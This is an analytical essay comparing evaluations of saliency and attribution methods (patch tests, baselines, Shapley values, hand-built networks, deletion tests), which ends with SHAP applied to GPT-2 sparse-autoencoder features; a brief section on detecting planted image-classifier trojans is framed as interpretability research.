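A null patch has no effect on the score compared with *noise*. Suppose the cat score is 4 whether a square contains the patch or noise, but drops to 3 if the square is black. The patch then adds nothing relative to a noise baseline but adds 1 relative to a black baseline, so a method that uses black would be right to give it some credit.

Khakzar and colleagues say their framework doesn't depend on the choice of reference, but they don't say which baseline they used for Integrated Gradients or DeepSHAP. In a 2021 paper that Khakzar reprints in his thesis, he and his co-authors used the default baseline of zero for Integrated Gradients. If they did so again here, the method explained how the output changed from the zero baseline, but they scored it as if it had explained the change from the noise image. Their code is public, so someone could rerun both methods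 with the noise image as the baseline. Gradient and GuidedBackProp use no baseline, so this wouldn't change their results.

The choice of baseline can decide which method wins, even for very simple models. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) examine the deletion test, which removes pixels and measures how fast the score falls. For a linear model with weights of 3 and 1 and an input of (1, 5), setting the first pixel to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting the second to zero lowers it by 5, so the second pixel matters more. But if the tester adds the same amount of noise to either pixel instead, the effect depends only on that pixel's weight, so the first matters more.

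Picard and colleagues prove that for a linear model, Integrated Gradients is among the best methods when the baseline is zero, and plain gradients are among the best when the tester adds uniform noise. They also tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet with over 2,000 photographs, and the rankings changed a lot with the baseline.

Even with a noise baseline, Integrated Gradients could fail the null-feature test without any error in the calculation. Let $c$ and $n$ run from 0 to 1 as the cat patch and the null patch fade in from noise, and suppose the cat score is

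$$F(c,n) = c - 3c\,n(1-n).$$

When the null patch is fully present or fully absent, the second term is zero. The patch is therefore null in every coalition, and the exact Shapley values are 1 for the cat patch and 0 for the null patch. But Integrated Gradients fades both patches in together, and the null patch lowers the cat score while it is partly visible. As a result, the method assigns 0.5 to each patch. Gradient does worse, because the derivative at the finished image is 3 for the null patch and 1 for the cat patch.

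The function is invented, and nobody has measured how often real networks behave like this, but it shows that "null" has two meanings. The axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues proved for Integrated Gradients requires zero attribution only for a variable that the function doesn't depend on at all. The patch test is stricter because it requires zero for any patch that makes no difference when fully present.

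### A null patch can contain pixels that matter

A block's Shapley value can differ from the sum of its pixels' Shapley values. Khakzar's thesis leaves this difference for future work, but it causes a problem for his own test, as a small made-up example shows (the calculation is not his).

Let player 1 be the cat patch, and let players 2 and 3 be the only two pixels of the null patch. The cat scores are:

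- $v(1)=1$
- $v(2)=v(3)=v(23)=0$
- $v(12)=v(13)=2$
- $v(123)=1$

The second patch is null as a whole. Adding both its pixels to plain noise leaves the score at 0, and adding both to the cat patch leaves it at 1. But adding either pixel alone to the cat patch raises the score from 1 to 2, and then adding the other brings it back to 1.

The three players can arrive in six orders. Pixel 2 adds nothing in the two orders where it comes first, or in the one where it follows only pixel 3. It adds 1 when it follows only the cat patch, and subtracts 1 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is therefore $(1-2)/6 = -1/6$. Pixel 3 has the same value, and the cat patch has 4/3. A perfect pixel-level method thus gives the null patch a total of −1/3, whereas its expected score in the test is zero.

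The error can also be in the opposite direction. If each pixel alone *lowers* the cat patch's score to 0, so that $v(12)=v(13)=0$, the values become 2/3 for the cat patch and 1/6 for each pixel. The null patch then gets half as much credit as the cat patch, so a perfect method would score 0.5, about the same as Integrated Gradients in the actual test.

How much this matters depends on how Khakzar and colleagues treated negative attributions, which they don't describe. If they kept the signs, errors in opposite directions would tend to cancel over 1,000 images, and a score near 1 would be hard to explain in this way. If they used absolute values, the errors would add up. Someone could check directly by replacing half of each null patch with noise and seeing whether the cat score changes.

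The problem also favours methods with coarse maps. A GradCAM cell covers a block of pixels, and Extremal Perturbation smooths its masks, so both come closer to treating a patch as one feature. Methods that score individual pixels are the most likely to fail because of what happens inside the patch.

### Which failures survive?

Khakzar partly answers these objections in his thesis. The methods that aim for Shapley values only approximate them, and such complicated methods are very hard to analyze theoretically. Experiments can therefore serve as "sanity checks on the final solutions", even if they can't measure precisely how wrong a method is.

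This defence works well for large failures that appear in several tests. FullGrad gives the null patch as much credit as the cat patch, and produces nearly the same map for two classes that depend on different patches. A different baseline, or interactions between pixels, would probably not explain both results. GuidedBackProp's failures are also convincing, because they agree with the earlier theoretical argument that the method largely reconstructs the image.

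It is less clear whether DeepSHAP's failure is real. It has the worst null-feature score, but in the two-patch test it assigns about two thirds of the credit to the right patch. Khakzar and colleagues see their result as practical confirmation of a 2020 paper by Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi, which showed that methods for approximating Shapley values can break the axioms. A real fault is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain because the baseline is unknown.

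Gradient fails as a measure of contribution, but it shows how sensitive the network's score is to small changes in each pixel, which Khakzar considers informative. The case against Integrated Gradients is the weakest because its test results are middling, its baseline is unknown, and it could fail the null-feature test while working as designed.

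## Do other tests agree, and where does the debate stand?

The patch test optimises the input so that the correct answer is known. Other researchers have set the correct answer through the training data, the network's wiring or its weights, and a method's ranking depends a lot on which they chose.

### Training data with only one useful clue

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, took images of pairs of similar bird species and replaced each species label with a random positive or negative label. They then altered part of each positive image, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring a region, and trained networks to predict the new labels. The birds carry no information about these labels, so a network can do better than chance on new images only by using the altered region.

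This closes a gap in earlier datasets. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues placed photographed dogs and birds on backgrounds that perfectly predicted the label, and assumed that a network would rely on the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on those images and found that it did well when shown only the background, but also when shown only the animal.

About 70 of their own 100 networks exceeded 95% accuracy. A faithful map of such a network should put nearly all its attribution inside the altered region, but none of the five methods they tested did so consistently. SHAP, the family that includes DeepSHAP, did best, with an average of 69% inside the region. A map with the same brightness everywhere would average 40%, the share of the image that the region covered on average. The methods also found a watermark more easily when it was present than when the network was relying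 on its absence.

The guarantee is slightly weaker than it looks, because accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, not the margin. Suppose the watermark moves the score by 10 in the right direction and the bird's colour moves it by 2 either way. The network is always right, but a faithful method might give a sixth of the credit to the bird. The patch test is stricter because it penalises any change in the score.

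### Regions that can't affect the output

Rao and colleagues put four photographs in a two-by-two grid, run each one through the convolutional layers separately, then give each its own classifier. The score for the top-left picture can't depend on the other three, so a saliency method that gives them any credit for it is wrong. The bottom-right picture shows the same class as the top-left one, which reveals methods that highlight a class wherever it appears.

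GradCAM fails this test because it weights each feature map by the average gradient over the whole grid. Suppose a map that detects dog ears has a gradient of 4 in the top-left quarter and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1, and GradCAM applies that weight everywhere, so it highlights an ear in the bottom-right picture as strongly as one in the top-left. Gradient, GuidedBackProp and Integrated Gradients do almost perfectly, because the gradient for a disconnected picture is zero.

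This nearly reverses the 2022 ranking, but the results don't conflict. Gradient methods are automatically correct when a patch has no connection to the output, whereas a null patch is connected but has no overall effect. GradCAM's averaging does no harm in a standard ResNet, where every position counts equally towards the class score, but it causes errors when positions count differently, as they do in this grid.

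Another experiment by Rao and colleagues is more relevant to the 2022 scores. They applied Integrated Gradients to the pixels of ordinary grids, with all four pictures connected, and it located the right picture poorly. When its map was heavily blurred, it did better than GradCAM on a VGG network. Blurring probably helps because positive and negative scores alternate from pixel to pixel, and the measure counts only the positive ones. If two neighbouring pixels in an irrelevant picture get +5 and −5, that picture receives 5 units of credit in the raw map but roughly none in the blurred one. Unless Khakzar and colleagues kept the negative scores, this noise may explain part of the middling result for Integrated Gradients in the patch test. Blurring the maps before scoring them would be an easy way to check.

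### Planted triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted faults in a trained ResNet and tested whether saliency maps could reveal them. They planted the faults by continuing to train the network on images, about one in 3,000 of which had a small sticker and a false label. Afterwards, the network classified images with a smiley-face sticker as "bullfrog" about 96% of the time. Security researchers call such a fault a trojan and the sticker its trigger.

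They compared the maps from 16 methods with the outline of the trigger on 100 images, and did the same for an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only Occlusion, which covers one region at a time and measures the change in output, consistently beat the edge detector. Gradient did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but Integrated Gradients and GuidedBackProp did not. The 16 methods don't include IBA, Extremal Perturbation or plain GradCAM, so this experiment can't confirm the 2022 paper's results favouring those three.

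Low scores here don't prove that a map is unfaithful, because the network may use only part of the sticker. The sticker covers 64 by 64 pixels of a 224-by-224 image. If the network uses a quarter of those pixels, a perfect map has a correlation of only 0.48 with the full outline. The measure also gives lower scores to methods that assign negative values to some of the trigger's pixels. Neither problem easily explains why a method would score below an edge detector.

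### A network built by hand

Zhang and colleagues set every weight of their networks themselves. They first show why designing the data isn't enough. They trained a network on two images. One had two rectangles, one in the centre and one near the edge, and the other had two round shapes in similar positions. The network classified both images correctly, and it still did so when shown only the shapes near the edge. With only the central shapes, its accuracy dropped to chance, so it had learned to ignore the centre.

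Their main hand-built network names the most common colour in an image. Each image has four patches of different colours on a dark grey background. To recognise a colour, the network needs to recognise exact numbers, which it does with

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big).$$

For whole numbers, this is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>5}$ from $I_{>4}$ gives a detector for the number 5. An input of 5 gives 1 − 0 = 1, while an input of 7 gives 1 − 1 = 0. A pixel counts as orange only if its red, green and blue values all match. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, and a softmax turns the counts into probabilities.

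This settles the role of every pixel. Pixels of the winning colour count for the answer, pixels of the other colours count against it, and background pixels count for nothing. A simpler network counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after dividing by 30. (This simpler one is the 17-layer network that Zhang and colleagues compare with a small ResNet to show that their designs are realistically complex.)

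A method passes if its F1 score reaches 0.5. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of the attribution that falls on relevant pixels, with recall $R$, which measures how fully the map covers the relevant pixels:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

This test is fairly easy to pass. A map that is equally bright everywhere has a recall of 1, so it would pass in any image where a third of the pixels are relevant. Zhang and colleagues treat only failures as conclusive, because a method that fails on one network isn't faithful in general, while a method that passes may still fail on another network.

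| Method | Patch test (2022) | Hand-built network |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM and IBA | Give the null patch little credit | Pass for pixels that count for the answer |
| Extremal Perturbation | Gives the null patch little credit, but fails with one patch | Passes for pixels that count for the answer, with low precision |
| Integrated Gradients | Gives the null patch about half as much credit as the contributing patch | Fails with a black baseline, passes with the true background |
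| DeepSHAP | Gives both patches about equal credit | Passes if signs don't matter, fails if they do |

The two verdicts on DeepSHAP are fairly consistent, even though they seem to conflict. In both tests, the method finds pixels that the network responds to but has trouble telling which class they support. The unsigned score doesn't measure this problem, because every coloured pixel is relevant to the answer one way or the other. The only irrelevant pixels are plain background, so nothing in these images resembles a null patch.

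The tests can even require different credit for the same feature. Suppose there are only two classes, and a cat patch and a boxer patch each raise their own class's raw score from 0 to 5. Removing the boxer patch leaves the raw cat score at 5, so the patch test requires zero credit for it. But removing it raises the *probability* of "cat" from 0.50 to 0.99, so by the standard of the hand-built network it should get negative credit.

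DeepSHAP's sign errors could also simply come from the wrong baseline. Zhang and colleagues ran it with a black baseline, although the true background has the value 20 (out of 255) in each colour channel. When they used the correct background for Integrated Gradients and Occlusion, both went from failing to passing. They don't report the same correction for DeepSHAP.

This small difference in brightness decides whether a method passes because the network reacts unpredictably to any colour, including black, that is neither a target nor the background. Zhang and colleagues designed it this way to imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar inputs. A trained network would probably react less abruptly to a slightly darker background, but the result still makes the unknown baseline in the 2022 test harder to overlook.

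The agreement about GradCAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation is also weaker than it looks. Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct answer for these three methods to allow for the methods' coarse maps. In an appendix that ranks eight methods on the pixels that count for the answer, IBA comes second and GradCAM last. But on the 17-layer network, IBA beats only a random map and a constant one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that IBA's objective may be better suited to choosing between classes than to computing a number.

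LIME, which scores whole segments of an image, fails the test with one standard segmentation program and passes comfortably with a more recent one. This supports Khakzar's point that attribution depends on how one divides the image.

### Is their criticism of the patch test fair?

Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier tests don't guarantee which features the network uses. The patch test measures each patch's effect, so the complaint doesn't really fit it. Zhang and colleagues also direct the complaint at the bird datasets, which isn't quite fair to Zhou and colleagues, because their networks can't reach high accuracy without the altered region.

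The appendix is fairer to the patch test, presenting it as an attempt to solve this problem. Its objections are that the generated images are unlike the training data and that nobody knows which parts of a patch contribute. The second objection is right, but the first seems less serious, because the network still computes a score from an image, however strange, and a faithful method should explain that score.

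The strangeness does limit how far the results carry over to photographs. The hand-built networks have this problem too, probably to a greater degree. Their exact answer is known for every pixel, but the network being explained is a colour counter rather than a classifier that someone might use.

### Do pixel-removal tests rank methods correctly?

Zhang and colleagues used cases where the right answer is known to check three tests that change pixels and measure the effect on the output. Besides deletion, they checked insertion, which adds pixels to a blank image, and Sensitivity-N, which removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the change in output follows the total attribution of those pixels. The table gives the rank correlations they reported between each test's ordering of the methods and the true ordering, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

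| Test | Network unaffected by unfamiliar colours | Network disturbed by unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This happens because of the usual problem with black replacement pixels. Even an irrelevant background pixel becomes an unfamiliar colour, which disturbs the output and makes the pixel appear to matter.

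The size of the effect is much less certain. According to the captions, the true ordering uses only pixels that count for the answer in the disturbed network, but all relevant pixels in the undisturbed one, so the comparison changes both the network and the pixels used. The appendix also describes the supposedly undisturbed network as still sensitive to unfamiliar colours, which contradicts its heading.

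The correlations also don't match the rankings printed with them. When recalculated from the printed ranks of the eight methods, they still fall, from 0.76 to −0.36 for insertion, from 0.67 to −0.19 for deletion and from 0.43 to 0.02 for Sensitivity-N, but I would not rely on any of these numbers.

On the 17-layer network, where the true background is black, the three tests agree almost perfectly with the true ordering (0.94, 0.98 and 1.00), and these figures do match the printed ranks. This agreement fits the explanation, but it is also nearly guaranteed by definition. Zhang and colleagues adapted the tests to check whether blackening one more pixel changes the count, and on this network a pixel is relevant exactly when blackening it changes the count.

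### What is a saliency map supposed to claim?

In his thesis, Khakzar says that conflicting evaluations each show a different aspect of an explanation, so removal tests and retraining can give different results without either being wrong.

Khakzar doesn't think the Shapley value settles the matter, even if someone could compute it. It depends on the baseline and on how the image is divided. It also defines relevance through removing features, and axioms based on removal will tend to favour methods that work the same way. He argues that one can also look for the features that carry predictive information, as IBA does, or for the regions that activate important neurons.

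That is reasonable, but it could excuse almost any failure unless we can say which aspect a method is supposed to show. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega offer a way to do this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). In their view, an explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but a list of important features doesn't come with a definite claim. They describe eight existing criteria by the altered inputs each one compares, the response it counts as favourable and how it combines the results.

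Two of these criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the cat's ear or whiskers alone are enough for a score of 0.6, having both adds nothing, and the fur adds 0.3, so the whole image scores 0.9. One explanation highlights the ear and another highlights the fur. *Sufficiency* measures the score when only the highlighted feature remains, which is 0.6 for the ear and 0.3 for the fur, so the ear is the better explanation. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score falls when the highlighted feature is removed. Removing the ear doesn't lower the score, because the whiskers remain, but removing the fur lowers it by 0.3, so the fur is the better explanation.

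Extremal Perturbation's low saturation score from 2022 reflects the same kind of mismatch, because its map marks a region that is enough for the prediction, while the test measures whether credit is shared equally.

Shanklin and colleagues suggest choosing a criterion based on what the explanation is for. For instance, US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting these reasons with Shapley values, using the profile of an approved applicant as the baseline. That baseline at least has an obvious connection to the applicant's question, whereas in image classification there is no equally obvious replacement for a feature such as a cat's ear.

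However, when GradCAM highlights a picture that is disconnected from the classifier, its map is wrong under any of these criteria. The picture could not have influenced the score, so not every disagreement is about what a map is supposed to show.

### SHAP inside a language model

Researchers now apply the same methods to features inside language models, where they can change a feature directly and observe the effect. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, a small language model from 2019. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's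 contribution. Then they changed the features one at a time and measured how much the language model's output shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

Averaged over many sentences, the SHAP scores correlated modestly with the size of a feature's effect (0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network) but not reliably with its direction. This resembles DeepSHAP's trouble with signs in the hand-built network, but averaging may be enough to cause it. Suppose a linear probe gives a feature a weight of 2, and the feature's value is 0 in one sentence and 4 in another, with a baseline of 2. Its SHAP scores are −4 and +4, which average to zero even though raising the feature always raises the probe's output. The probe's weights correlated with direction (0.41). SHAP scores for single sentences also correlated with direction better than the averages did, but still weakly.

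Another problem with the test is that SHAP explains the probe, while the effect is measured on the language model. If the two use a feature differently, even a perfectly faithful explanation of the probe will look wrong.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. The attribution methods ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one about 79% of the time when the edit added a positive or negative clause, but 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing, when it deleted the only sentiment word. The bird experiments showed a similar weakness with missing watermarks.

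On the neural-network probe, the rankings from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much better than with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore not much evidence that they are right.
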